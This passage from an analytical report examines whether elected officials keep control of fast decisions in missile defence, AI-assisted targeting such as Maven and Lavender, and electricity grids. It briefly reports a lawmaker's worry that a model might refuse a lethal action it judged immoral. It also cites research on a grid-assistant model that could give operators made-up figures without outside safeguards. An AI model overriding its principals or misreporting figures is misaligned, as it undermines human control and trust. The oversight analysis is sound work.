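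Golden Dome, the Trump administration's planned missile defence network, would leave even less time. It would include interceptors in orbit that could hit a missile during its boost phase, while its engines are still burning. Space Systems Command, part of the US Space Force, has signed 20 agreements with 12 companies and plans to demonstrate the interceptors as part of the network by 2028. The command considers AI necessary to counter fast, manoeuvrable missiles. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, told senators in May 2026 that an autonomous interceptor could "hopefully" hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch, before it released decoys. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reported his remarks.

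If detecting and tracking the missile took 30 seconds and the nearest interceptor needed 50 seconds to reach it, ten seconds would be left to decide. A long-range ballistic missile that burned for three minutes would leave 100 seconds. A duty officer might be able to approve a shot in that time, but the president could hardly join a conference and hear the evidence. After its engines stop, a missile coasts through space for much longer. That allows more time for approval, but it also makes warheads harder to distinguish from decoys. The Defense Innovation Unit is seeking sensors for that task, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon’s Commercial Tech Hub on the Hunt for Missile Tracking Sensors*.

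Even a weapon designed only to destroy incoming missiles can be dangerous to automate, because in the first 90 seconds of flight a rocket carrying a satellite can look much like one carrying a warhead. Shooting down another country's satellite launch could kill people if the rocket had a crew, and might start the war the system was supposed to prevent.

The threshold used earlier for network defence applies here too. Suppose a country launches 100 rockets a year for peaceful purposes or tests, and the chance that it attacks in a given year is 1 in 1,000. Each launch then has roughly a 1 in 100,000 chance of being an attack. If losing a city would be 10,000 times as bad as wrongly destroying a rocket, an interception system should fire only when the chance of an attack exceeds about 1 in 10,000. It should therefore hold fire in normal times but fire in a crisis that makes an attack 100 times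 as likely.

A president could make that decision by keeping automatic fire off until a crisis begins. The country would then lack the boost-phase layer in a surprise attack, so commanders might want to leave automatic fire on permanently. The president would have to weigh the risk of a surprise attack against the risk of shooting down a peaceful rocket, and would have months to do so before the system entered service.

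Current US policy allows either arrangement. A Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, explain that this does not require a person to control each shot. A person can assess the situation and deploy a weapon, which may then operate autonomously. The Pentagon must tell Congress within 30 days if it waives the directive. Michael told senators that the directive "absolutely needs updating".

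The Senate committee's draft would add requirements for ways to intervene, records of how systems select targets, and a database of failures and near misses. Intervention would achieve little in ten seconds, but the records could reveal a bad firing rule before it caused a disaster, if there were people to study them. However, Liang notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office responsible for operational testing by two-thirds.

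### Applying the four tests

The table covers a US president whose advisers understand the systems. It separates short-range interception, which armed forces already carry out, from the boost-phase interception planned for Golden Dome.

| Decision | In time? | Able to judge? | Possible without AI? | Able to set the rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept a nuclear warning | Only just, unless willing to wait | Only with independent evidence | Yes, while trained staff remain | In principle, but many of the rules are technical and secret |
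| Launch nuclear weapons | Yes, since nothing launches without an order | Only as well as they can judge the warning | Yes | Yes |
| Fire a Patriot or Aegis interceptor | Almost never | Mostly afterwards | Yes against most aircraft, poorly against missiles | Yes, through orders to commanders |
| Intercept a missile in its boost phase | No | Poorly, since rockets look alike | Yes, by relying on other defences and deterrence | Yes, especially before deployment |

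The decision to launch clearly passes three of the four tests, but whether it passes the fourth depends on the warning. Even if a law forbade AI from launching weapons, a president might still have to act on an AI assessment that nobody else had time to check. The president would make the decision, but on evidence selected by software whose rules elected officials may never have seen.

Nuclear warning is not yet reserved to AI systems. Agahi notes that human operators still interpret the data from early-warning systems, and a president can choose to wait. The risk of it becoming reserved would grow if the armed forces cut those operators, used one AI system to interpret every sensor, and kept war plans that depended on launching before impact. Any president could change those plans by order, although a successor could change them back.

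Officials fail the time test with the Patriot and Aegis, but they can compensate by controlling the rules. The Tornado inquiry shows how much those rules can matter. Narrower criteria for identifying Iraqi missiles might have saved the aircraft without requiring the crew to decide any faster.

Boost-phase interception fails the time and judgement tests more clearly than any other decision in the table, but elected officials have unusual power over it because the system does not yet exist. The administration requested about $17.5 billion for Golden Dome in the 2027 budget, and MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reported that Senate appropriators offered $9.4 billion. Congress could make the money conditional on seeing the rules for automatic fire. Insisting on this would be harder once the interceptors were in orbit and military plans relied on them.

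## Who decides what is struck when AI proposes the targets?

Armed forces now use AI to find targets on the ground, including buildings and vehicles with people inside, as well as to intercept incoming missiles. The Pentagon says that a person makes every decision to attack. But software may already have determined which possible targets and what evidence that person sees.

### One target through Maven

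The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to apply machine learning to drone video. Google was the first technology partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. The data company Palantir took over and built the current platform, the Maven Smart System. The Tom's Hardware article *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* describes how the software works. A hypothetical target, a lorry that may carry a missile launcher, helps show which steps involve people.

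Maven uses more than 150 data sources, according to Palantir, including satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals. An algorithm trained on millions of labelled images picks out a lorry and classifies it as a possible launcher. A yellow box appears around the lorry on the operator's screen, where blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones. The lorry then joins a list of candidate targets, ideally ranked by the commander's priorities. The AI Asset Tasking Recommender proposes an aircraft and a bomb.

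A military lawyer considers whether the lorry is a lawful target and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. An officer approves or rejects the strike, and a crew carries it out.

People can stop the attack at several points, but at each one they start from the software's output. The lawyer assesses a lorry that the software has already labelled a "launcher". If a nearby clinic is missing from the no-strike data, no blue outline appears around it to prompt anyone to ask about it.

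A 2019 strike in Syria shows how much detection alone can matter. US special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, and most surveillance was focused there. As Shabibi (2026) recounts in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, who said they had been driving home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. The commander gave the order, but he probably would have had no reason to without Maven's detection.

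### How long a reviewer has

Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, director of the US agency that analyses satellite imagery, told a Palantir conference in March 2026 that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. Tom's Hardware repeats a SpaceNews report that Maven helped US forces process 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war against Iran. It also repeats a claim that the army's 18th Airborne Corps has matched the output of a 2,000-person targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people. All three claims need some caution, since Whitworth was praising a system his own agency oversaw and the other two are second-hand.

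The table shows how much time the first two rates would leave for each target if every target had one reviewer and reviewers took no breaks.

| Rate | 1 reviewer | 20 reviewers | 200 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 an hour | 3.6 seconds | 72 seconds | 12 minutes |
| 1,000 in 24 hours | 86 seconds | 29 minutes | 4.8 hours |

The staffing claim implies that staff time per target has fallen to a hundredth of what it was. If the old cell spent two hours of work on a target, the new one spends 72 seconds.

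If a lawyer needs 15 minutes per target, reviewing 1,000 targets an hour would occupy 250 lawyers at once, which is hard to imagine. The reported rate for Iran would need only 11 at a time, and planners had probably studied many of those targets before the war. Staff can also discard most recommendations, so Whitworth's figure doesn't show that anyone approves strikes in 3.6 seconds. But it does suggest that finding targets no longer limits the pace of a campaign. A commander who wants more strikes must either add reviewers or give each target less time, and cutting the time requires no extra staff.

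### Lavender

The most detailed allegation that human review had become nominal concerns Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark people as suspected militants. His sources, six Israeli intelligence officers, said that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people early in the war, and that the army had widely adopted its lists after manually checking several hundred names and finding about 90 per cent of them correct. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man.

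If the error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Checking a target's sex would catch very few of those mistakes. If the sources are right, the army chose to keep the reviews short, since it could have checked each name more thoroughly. Spending 15 minutes on each of 37,000 names would take 9,250 hours, which 50 officers could finish in under five weeks.

The army denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its analysts had to verify independently that each target met the legal conditions for an attack. The two accounts differ most on what that verification involved in practice, and outsiders cannot settle the question without the army's records.

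Abraham's sources also blamed much of the harm on permissions that people had set. Commanders reportedly accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a single junior militant, and the list grew when the army widened its definition of a militant. The Foreign Service Journal (2026), which cites the +972 report, describes the danger of AI targeting as a "permission structure" that is possibly untraceable and likely unaccountable. This description fits the allegations better than the idea that a machine overruled its users, because the officers could have rejected any name on the list.

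### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, in the opening hours of the war with Iran, a US Tomahawk missile hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, beside a Revolutionary Guards naval base. A Bloomberg report carried by NDTV gave an estimate of 120 children killed. Futurism's *The Military's AI Fever Is Leading Into Disaster, Critics Say* gave a toll of more than 175 students and staff.

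The Pentagon announced an investigation, but public accounts have not established whether AI had any part in choosing the target. Futurism reported in March that this was unknown, and Just Security later wrote that the extent of any contribution was not yet clear. A US senator, quoted in Mehr News Agency's *US senator wants clarity on AI role in US-Israel war on Iran*, said she had no reason to believe that AI had been involved in targeting in Iran, but needed to know for a fact. Yet *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy in Focus, cites Reuters for the claim that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes there. Legislators who cannot easily find out whether the military used AI can hardly judge how well it worked.

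The senator worried about a school being bombed because the data were ten years old. Old records could mislead a human analyst as easily as an algorithm, so keeping AI out of targeting would not remove that danger. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that more automation might help, for example by checking targets against public sites such as Google Maps and flagging anomalies for a person to examine.

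The military may not always know whether AI helped to choose a target. In February 2024 US aircraft carried out 85 strikes in one night against Iranian-backed groups in Iraq and Syria, and an official later said that Maven had helped to choose targets. One strike, in the Iraqi town of al-Qaim, killed a 20-year-old student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. According to Press.lv's *Проект Maven*, the military acknowledged that it had probably killed him but could not say whether it had used AI for that strike.

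### Did Maven increase civilian deaths?

In an article that The Intercept published with the monitoring group Airwars in November 2026, Shabibi examines this question in Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017. According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), Airwars recorded 64 alleged US strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before Maven arrived, and 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths in the two years after.

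Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. The first period had 0.39 recorded deaths per strike, and at that rate 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. More strikes account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and a higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19. The share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians also rose, from about 1 in 7 to more than 1 in 5, but with so few strikes that difference could easily be due to chance.

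The rules changed at nearly the same time. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Donald Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. The first period thus includes about 15 months under the strict rule and nine under the looser one, while all of the second came after the change. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes.

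The analysis cannot separate Maven's effect from that of these decisions, and Shabibi acknowledges that it is "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases. He argues that the figures offer no evidence that Maven reduced harm. That is a fair reply to the system's promoters, but the figures don't show that Maven increased harm either, since deaths might have risen even more under the looser rules without it. Early accuracy figures do not help much. Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* reports that the first models correctly detected fewer than 30 per cent of objects in unfamiliar terrain, but those models are long out of date and had trained on footage from Somalia itself.

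A better study would compare strikes that began with a detection by Maven to strikes that began with a detection by a person, in the same months and under the same rules. *Maven's dawn*, the version published by Airwars, notes that the number of US strikes in Iraq and Syria that Maven aided remains classified. The government could do the comparison itself if it kept the right records, but the answer about al-Qaim suggests that it did not always keep them.

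### From approving strikes to monitoring them

The main US rule is still Pentagon Directive 3000.09, whose current version dates from January 2023. It requires human judgment over the use of force and senior officials' review of autonomous weapons, but it doesn't cover Maven, which only recommends targets. According to Bot Mutiny, a proposed United Nations treaty on autonomous weapons would have the same gap because its definition covers only systems that both select a target and strike it.

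The defence act for 2026 declared targeting and launch authorisation "inherently governmental". In US law, that term usually describes work that government staff must do rather than contractors. The declaration therefore restricts Palantir more clearly than it restricts an officer who follows Palantir's software.

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine, the manual that describes how US forces choose what to attack. The manual is unclassified, but the Pentagon has not released it. According to Bloomberg's account, which NDTV carried in June, a new chapter on the future describes an expected move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring." It adds that fast-moving wars and rivals' progress may require completely autonomous systems. The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI output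 without human oversight and holds commanders responsible for obeying the law of war.

The change the chapter forecasts would be large, though the forecast does not permit any particular system to fire. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 targets in an hour and 20 officers each need 15 minutes to review one, so that together they can review 80. If every strike needs an officer's approval, at most 80 go ahead and the other 920 wait, so a shortage of reviewers slows the war down. If the system acts unless someone stops it, those 920 strikes go ahead without review.

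On 5 June 2026 Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. It also requires an annual review of the directive and the deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) suggests the memorandum could signal a major change in policy on autonomous weapons. Military Times still cited the 2023 version of the directive on 16 September, so the Pentagon had probably not published a replacement by then. It could have issued one without publishing it, as it did with the doctrine.

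Congress has been moving towards tighter rules. Liang reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence act would require commanders to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force" and operators to have enough data to supervise a system. The draft also urges the Pentagon to use the technology as much as possible. The House committee's version bears more directly on Maven because it would extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning and target selection, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called that extension a "big change".

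A separate bill from Senator Elissa Slotkin would ban autonomous weapons from killing without human authorisation. *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) reviewed the proposals in July and concluded that important gaps remained in civilian protection. None of the new provisions in the two committee drafts had become law by mid-November.

### What an approval proves

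A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This is compatible with everything known about Maven, and with the new doctrine, since the official was describing the present and the chapter describes a possible future. But the meaning of "critical" is open to dispute, and the official did not say how long approvals take or how often officers refuse.

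Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 argued that an approval button does not prove that a person is in charge, Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute quoted by Futurism, also warns of automation bias among commanders, who are supposed to verify AI-generated targets independently.

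Both positions can be true, because the Pentagon is describing who gives the order, while the witnesses are describing what that person knows. The aircraft experiments described earlier suggest that approval works best when reviewers have independent evidence. A lawyer has much more of it when checking a yellow box against a fresh drone image than when checking it against a summary that another AI system wrote from the same data. US commands are starting to receive intelligence reports written entirely by machines.

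The Pentagon could test its claim by inserting false targets into exercises and counting how many the reviewers reject. If they caught 95 out of 100, the witnesses' worry would look much weaker. A low rejection rate in real operations would prove little, since it could mean that the recommendations are good or that nobody examines them.

The Associated Press' *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) reports that Representative John McGuire worried a model might refuse US forces a lethal action it judged immoral. Such a refusal would be a practical veto. But if the model only proposes targets, an officer can strike without its agreement, so a refusal would matter mainly where the forces could no longer work without the model. So far, the more obvious refusals have come from the supplier, as when Anthropic, whose models Maven uses, fell out with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons.

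### War aims, target categories and accepted harm

An elected government decides whether to fight, what it wants to achieve, which kinds of target its forces may attack and how much harm to civilians it will accept. It does not normally choose individual targets. A president can quickly change the rules on targets and civilian harm. Trump reportedly removed the near-certainty requirement for strikes in Somalia within weeks of taking office, and strikes there increased.

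The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, has used the same powers more openly. According to Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*, he advocates "maximum lethality" and has criticised "stupid rules of engagement". The Brennan Center found that he had closed the Pentagon's centre for protecting civilians and halved the staff of its operational testing office. No AI system stopped him from making these choices. A successor could reverse them, though hiring and training new staff would take longer than dismissing the old staff did.

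Hegseth is also planning a military command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the president could create it alone but would have to notify Congress within 60 days, and the Senate would have to confirm its commander. President Aylwin had no comparable say over who led Chile's army.

Faster targeting can still increase the number of deaths a political decision permits. Suppose a minister accepts an average of one civilian death for every four strikes, expecting about 100 strikes in a campaign and therefore about 25 deaths. If AI raises the number of strikes to 2,000, the same rule permits 500 deaths. A minister who wants to control the total has to limit it directly, for example by requiring a new political decision once estimated deaths reach 50.

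Technical settings can have a similar effect. If engineers lower the confidence threshold at which Maven draws a yellow box, officers will see more possible targets, and probably more mistaken ones. If a politician forbids attacks on schools, the ban protects only the buildings correctly labeled as schools in the data.

### Applying the four tests

The table assumes that current US practice continues and a person must approve each strike. "In time" refers to the officers who act on the government's instructions, except in the last two rows, where politicians decide.

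| Decision | In time? | Able to judge? | Possible without AI? | Able to set the rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike a fixed target | Yes, if there are enough reviewers | Yes, with recent and independent evidence | Yes, but for far fewer targets | Yes |
| Strike a moving target | Sometimes only just | Often poorly | Yes, but many would escape | Yes, through rules of engagement |
| Set target categories and accepted harm | Yes | Only partly, without data on results | Yes | Yes |
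| Start or end a campaign | Yes | Yes, though AI may shape the intelligence | Yes | Yes |

Officials come closest to losing control over the decision to strike when the target is moving. An officer may have a minute before a vehicle reaches a crowded street, and little evidence beyond the label on the screen. Unless the target is a launcher about to fire, waiting is still usually safer than it is for a Patriot crew, because a lorry that gets away may be found again later.

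The military's dependence on Maven is growing faster than any loss of legal authority. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary ordered that Maven become a "program of record", which gives it stable funding over several years. Tom's Hardware reports that it already had more than 20,000 users. If 20 people really can do the work of 2,000 with Maven, a staff that handles 1,000 targets a day would handle about ten without it. In a war of choice, a president could accept that slower pace. Against an enemy using similar systems, switching Maven off might mean losing, so the president would have to try to correct its faults while it ran.

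Congress can reduce that risk before such a war by paying for enough trained analysts and requiring forces to practise without Maven. The Senate draft's requirement to record how systems select targets would also let investigators find out whether AI had proposed striking a building like the school in Minab. Most of those records would still be secret from the public, so oversight would depend largely on whether the armed services committees asked to see them.

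## Who controls an electricity grid when seconds count?

Electricity grids relied on equipment that acts faster than people long before missile defences did. They are harder to do without than almost any other public service, since trains, phones and hospitals all need power. Even so, officials have mostly kept control of the grid, because the fastest equipment follows simple rules that people set in advance, and AI systems still mainly advise the people who make the slower decisions.

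### From milliseconds to years

A grid stores very little energy, so power stations must generate as much electricity as customers use at every moment. In Europe the current alternates 50 times a second, a frequency of 50 hertz (Hz). If customers use more power than the stations produce, the generators slow down and the frequency falls; if they use less, it rises. Several layers of control keep supply and demand equal and protect the equipment.

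| Time scale | What happens | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | Protective relays disconnect a line or generator when current or voltage passes a limit | The limits, in advance |
| Seconds | Generators and batteries adjust their output as the frequency changes (frequency response) | How much response to require or buy |
| Every few seconds | A central computer sends new output targets to power stations (automatic generation control) | The formula, and which stations take part |
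| Minutes to hours | Operators and market software choose which stations run (dispatch) | Individual cases, within market rules |
| Years | Companies and regulators plan new lines and power stations | Almost everything |

A short calculation shows why people cannot do the work of the fastest layers. When a grid suddenly loses P megawatts (MW) of generation, its frequency at first falls each second by

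50 × P / (2 × H × S) Hz.

Here S is the total capacity of the generators that are running, and H is how many seconds the energy stored in their spinning parts could supply that capacity. Suppose an isolated grid has 30,000 MW of generators running, H is 3 seconds, and a fault cuts off 1,500 MW. The frequency falls by about 0.42 Hz a second, so it reaches 49 Hz in 2.4 seconds unless something responds.

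If frequency response is not enough, automatic equipment disconnects customers. Committee 28-A's *Non-confidential version of the report of the committee* (2025), from a government inquiry, lists Spain's thresholds. The equipment first cuts off pumps that store energy by moving water uphill, at 49.5 and 49.3 Hz, and then other customers in six steps between 49 and 48 Hz. A 2020 ministerial order requires power stations to stay connected until the frequency falls to 47.5 Hz.

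Ministers and regulators can read the thresholds at which this equipment disconnects a town, have engineers test them in simulations, and change them. So although no minister takes part in the disconnection itself, the equipment's speed alone does not make the grid a reserved domain.

### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, a blackout cut all power to mainland Spain and Portugal, affecting more than 50 million people. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators to investigate. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) attributes the blackout to several interacting causes, most of which concerned voltage.

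Voltage has to stay within limits everywhere on the grid, and it tends to rise when long lines carry little power. Operators lower it with equipment that absorbs reactive power, which flows back and forth along the lines without doing useful work. Some power stations can absorb more as the voltage rises. Shunt reactors, which are large coils, absorb a roughly fixed amount, and operators in Spain connected them by hand.

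| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 and 12:19 | Voltage and power flows start to swing back and forth; each episode dies down within five minutes |
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise quickly |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, cutting off 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW disconnects across several provinces |
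| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:20 | The frequency passes the first threshold for cutting off pumps, and all the remaining thresholds within two seconds |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:30 | The peninsula has no power |

Operators had time to respond to the swings. They reduced exports and reconnected seven high-voltage lines, which calmed the swings but also raised the voltage. They disconnected several shunt reactors while the voltage was low, then connected five between 12:26 and 12:28 as it rose. They also asked for a gas power station to start, but the fastest one available in the south needed an hour and a half.

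Operators could do little after 12:32. Spain had connected about 58 per cent of its shunt reactor capacity. If operators had understood the problem at once and worked at the pace of a few minutes earlier, they could have connected perhaps three more reactors in the 78 seconds before the mass disconnections began. They also had no live display of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators were supplying, according to pv magazine.

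*Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the American non-profit research institute EPRI, adds that operators had made more than a hundred manual changes affecting voltage that morning. Software that warns operators of new risks typically runs every five to fifteen minutes, so a quick series of changes can outdate its last report. EPRI could not establish which tools the Spanish control room had or how they performed.

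### Rules that failed beforehand

Many of the causes of Spain's blackout were rules that people could have changed years earlier. Most wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. When their output fell, they absorbed less and the voltage rose further. For many years Spain had required renewable plants to be able to control voltage but had not used that capability, according to a presentation EPRI (2025) gave to Texas's grid operator. The Spanish operator was due to start using it in late 2025.

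Spain also let its main lines reach 435 kilovolts (kV), compared with 420 kV elsewhere in Europe. Generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age, so the safety margin was 5 kV at most. Some disconnected below those limits because their owners had set the protective equipment wrongly. Digital Substation, a trade site, traces the 435 kV allowance to a procedure from 1998.

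The automatic disconnection of customers worked as designed, but it was designed for a shortage of power. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that the panel found such plans poorly equipped to stop a fast collapse that started with high voltage. Disconnecting customers can even make high voltage worse, because the lines then carry less power. The panel's analysis, quoted in UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*, also indicates that even much more inertia, the energy stored in spinning machines, would not have kept the peninsula synchronized with Europe, although some commentators blamed too little inertia.

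The companies involved disagree about who was at fault. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, argued that its reactors had worked and that certain power stations had failed to control voltage as required. EPRI's review, which the generating companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for, emphasises that unusually few stations able to control voltage were running. The panel's findings support part of each account, and it assigned no liability. Experts from two unaffected operators led the panel, which also included an expert from Red Eléctrica.

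One of the panel's recommendations is to connect shunt reactors automatically. That would take one more decision away from control-room staff, but an engineer could write the rule in a sentence that regulators could understand and revise, such as "connect this reactor if the voltage stays above 420 kV for five seconds". Elected officials would keep all the control they had in April 2025, and they might gain some, because the grid would follow a rule they had approved instead of depending on how quickly staff acted.

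### What AI does in control rooms

None of the causes the panel identified involved AI. Grid operators have adopted AI first for tasks where a person can still decide what to do with the result. ERCOT operates most of the Texas grid, and its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes using machine learning to make forecasts more accurate and give operators real-time recommendations. A working group at CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, examined whether AI could help operators follow a growing amount of data.

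A forecast can largely determine what a grid operator does, even though it doesn't control any equipment. If a model forecasts tomorrow's solar output with a stated margin of error of 1,000 MW, the operator may buy 1,000 MW of reserve. If the true margin is 3,000 MW, the operator has bought too little without making any obvious mistake. Comparing each day's forecast with the outcome would soon expose a model that was often overconfident, but not one that failed only in a once-in-twenty-years storm.

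Language models are being introduced as assistants that run simulations. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) presents a tool that lets AI agents turn an engineer's request into grid simulations and summarise the results. It calls this a first step and treats human oversight as a requirement, partly because of European law. *An Agentic Framework for Automated Power System Studies and Grid Connection Assessment* (2026) uses agents for a more consequential task, assessing requests to connect to the grid.

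A language model may give grid operators made-up figures. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026) describes a control-room assistant that works on a digital twin, a simulated copy of the grid that uses live measurements. Ordinary software outside the model enforces the rules and puts the simulation's figures on the operator's screen, so the model cannot alter them. The safeguards worked with four different language models but failed when the researchers removed that software. Correct figures could still mislead an operator if the model selected the wrong simulation.

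Reinforcement learning comes closest to controlling the grid itself. A program tries actions in a simulated grid, receives a score for keeping the lines within their limits, and learns which actions work. It can redirect power by changing how lines connect at substations, which may be cheaper than paying power stations to change their output. Twenty substations with ten possible arrangements each have 10²⁰ combinations. *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) describes how RTE, the French grid operator, and its partners set up competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network to test such methods.

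Relays, frequency response and automatic generation control all act on the transmission grid without an operator's approval, but they follow fixed settings and formulas. None of these papers reports a learned AI model switching equipment on a live transmission grid by itself, though operators may have unpublished trials.

Such a model also probably would not have prevented the blackout in Spain. The learning methods in *Power Grid Topology Control* mostly address the steady state, after flows have settled, while the Spanish grid collapsed in seconds. Europe had never had a blackout of this kind, so a model trained on past events would have had no example to learn from, though engineers could have simulated one. AI might have helped more between 12:03 and 12:30, if it had predicted quickly enough that reconnecting lines would raise the voltage.

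### Restoring power by hand in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015, attackers took remote control of computers at three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. The attack on one of them, Kyivoblenergo, began at about 3.35 p.m. and disconnected 30 substations, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) by E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's centre for sharing information about threats. CyOTE's *Case Study Ukraine 2015* (2025), from the US Idaho National Laboratory, adds that the attackers disrupted the telephone system's backup power and ruined devices that linked the control software to equipment.

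The companies took the control software offline and sent engineers to the substations to switch the equipment to manual and close the circuit breakers by hand. Every customer had power again within three to six hours. SANS, which trains security specialists, praised the staff but warned that utilities more reliant on automation may be unable to restore large parts of their systems this way. Another cyberattack cut power to part of Kyiv a year later, and C4ISRNET's *How a power grid got hacked* (2017) reports that power was back by 1.05 a.m.

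The speed of such a recovery depends heavily on how many crews a company can send. If a crew needs an hour to reach and restart a substation, ten crews can restore 30 substations in three hours. A company that had automated its substations and kept only three crews would need ten hours. It would also struggle to keep someone at each site until the control software worked again.

Ukraine's task was also easier than Spain's, because the transmission grid around the affected companies still had power. In April 2025 Spanish operators had to restart a dead grid, using power from France and Morocco and hydroelectric stations that can start without outside electricity. They restored power in small areas and then joined them together. Attempts to restart several regions from within, including Galicia and Andalusia, failed. About half of demand was still without power at 10 p.m., and it took until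 7 a.m. to restore almost all of it.

The causes of delay listed in Power Magazine include voice communication failures and renewable generation that operators could not control. Both matter for a more automated grid. Nobody can manually balance the output of a million rooftop solar panels the way a crew can close a breaker by hand. The panel recommended realistic restart tests at least every three years and voice links that would work for 24 hours without the public telephone network.

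A grid operator could withdraw an AI system today without having to send out crews. It could go back to an older forecasting method, and the relays would keep working. Its staff's skills may be a weaker point. EPRI notes that Europe has no common standard for training or certifying system operators, that some companies train them only on the job, and that existing simulators reproduce modern grids poorly. North American operators have to meet a common standard. If staff came to rely on AI recommendations before training improved, their ability to manage without AI could decline unnoticed.

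### Who loses power first, and who pays to avoid it?

Engineers usually write the order in which equipment disconnects customers, but much of that order is a political choice. Disconnecting Spain's pumps first is easy to defend, because a delay in moving water uphill hurts almost nobody. Choosing between a steelworks and a suburb is harder, as is deciding whether the same suburb should always lose power first.

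Even a purely technical improvement can change who loses power. Current schemes often disconnect rooftop solar along with homes, which can worsen a shortage at midday. The panel suggested leaving an area connected while it is sending power to the grid. That makes engineering sense, but the cuts would then tend to fall on areas with little rooftop solar. If those areas are also poorer, a minister might want to compensate them or rotate the cuts.

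Choices about who loses power first could be hidden in the goal designers give an AI system. Suppose a program minimises the economic cost of a power cut, and values each lost kilowatt-hour at 20 euros for factories and 10 euros for homes. It will cut off homes first whenever it can. A minister who approved a system to "minimise the cost of outages" might not know that they had also approved those values.

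How much reserve to buy is a similar question. If extra reserve costs 40 million euros a year and lowers the annual chance of a national blackout from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, it is worth buying only if a blackout would cost more than 4 billion euros. Economists can estimate lost production, but elected officials should partly decide how to value fear, missed medical care and a night in a stopped train. They also decide how much more customers should pay for a safer grid. EPRI notes that operators in Spain took emergency actions in order of cost rather than effectiveness.

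Data centres make decisions about whom to disconnect more consequential. A 300 MW data centre uses as much power as 600,000 homes averaging half a kilowatt each. Disconnecting it in an emergency could keep the power on in a city, but it might also cut off access to hospital records or shut down the grid operator's own AI tools. Officials face a similar choice, with more time to make it, when they decide whether a data centre may connect to the grid ahead of a housing estate. An AI agent could help engineers assess both requests, but it cannot determine which one deserves the remaining capacity.

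### Applying the four tests

The table applies to a European grid with current technology. "In time" refers to control-room staff in the first three rows and to officials and regulators in the last two.

| Decision | In time? | Able to judge? | Possible without AI? | Able to set the rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnect a faulty line or generator | No | Yes, from recordings afterwards | Yes, since relays do not need it | Yes, if someone checks the settings |
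| Cut off customers in an emergency | No | Yes, afterwards | Yes | Yes, in advance |
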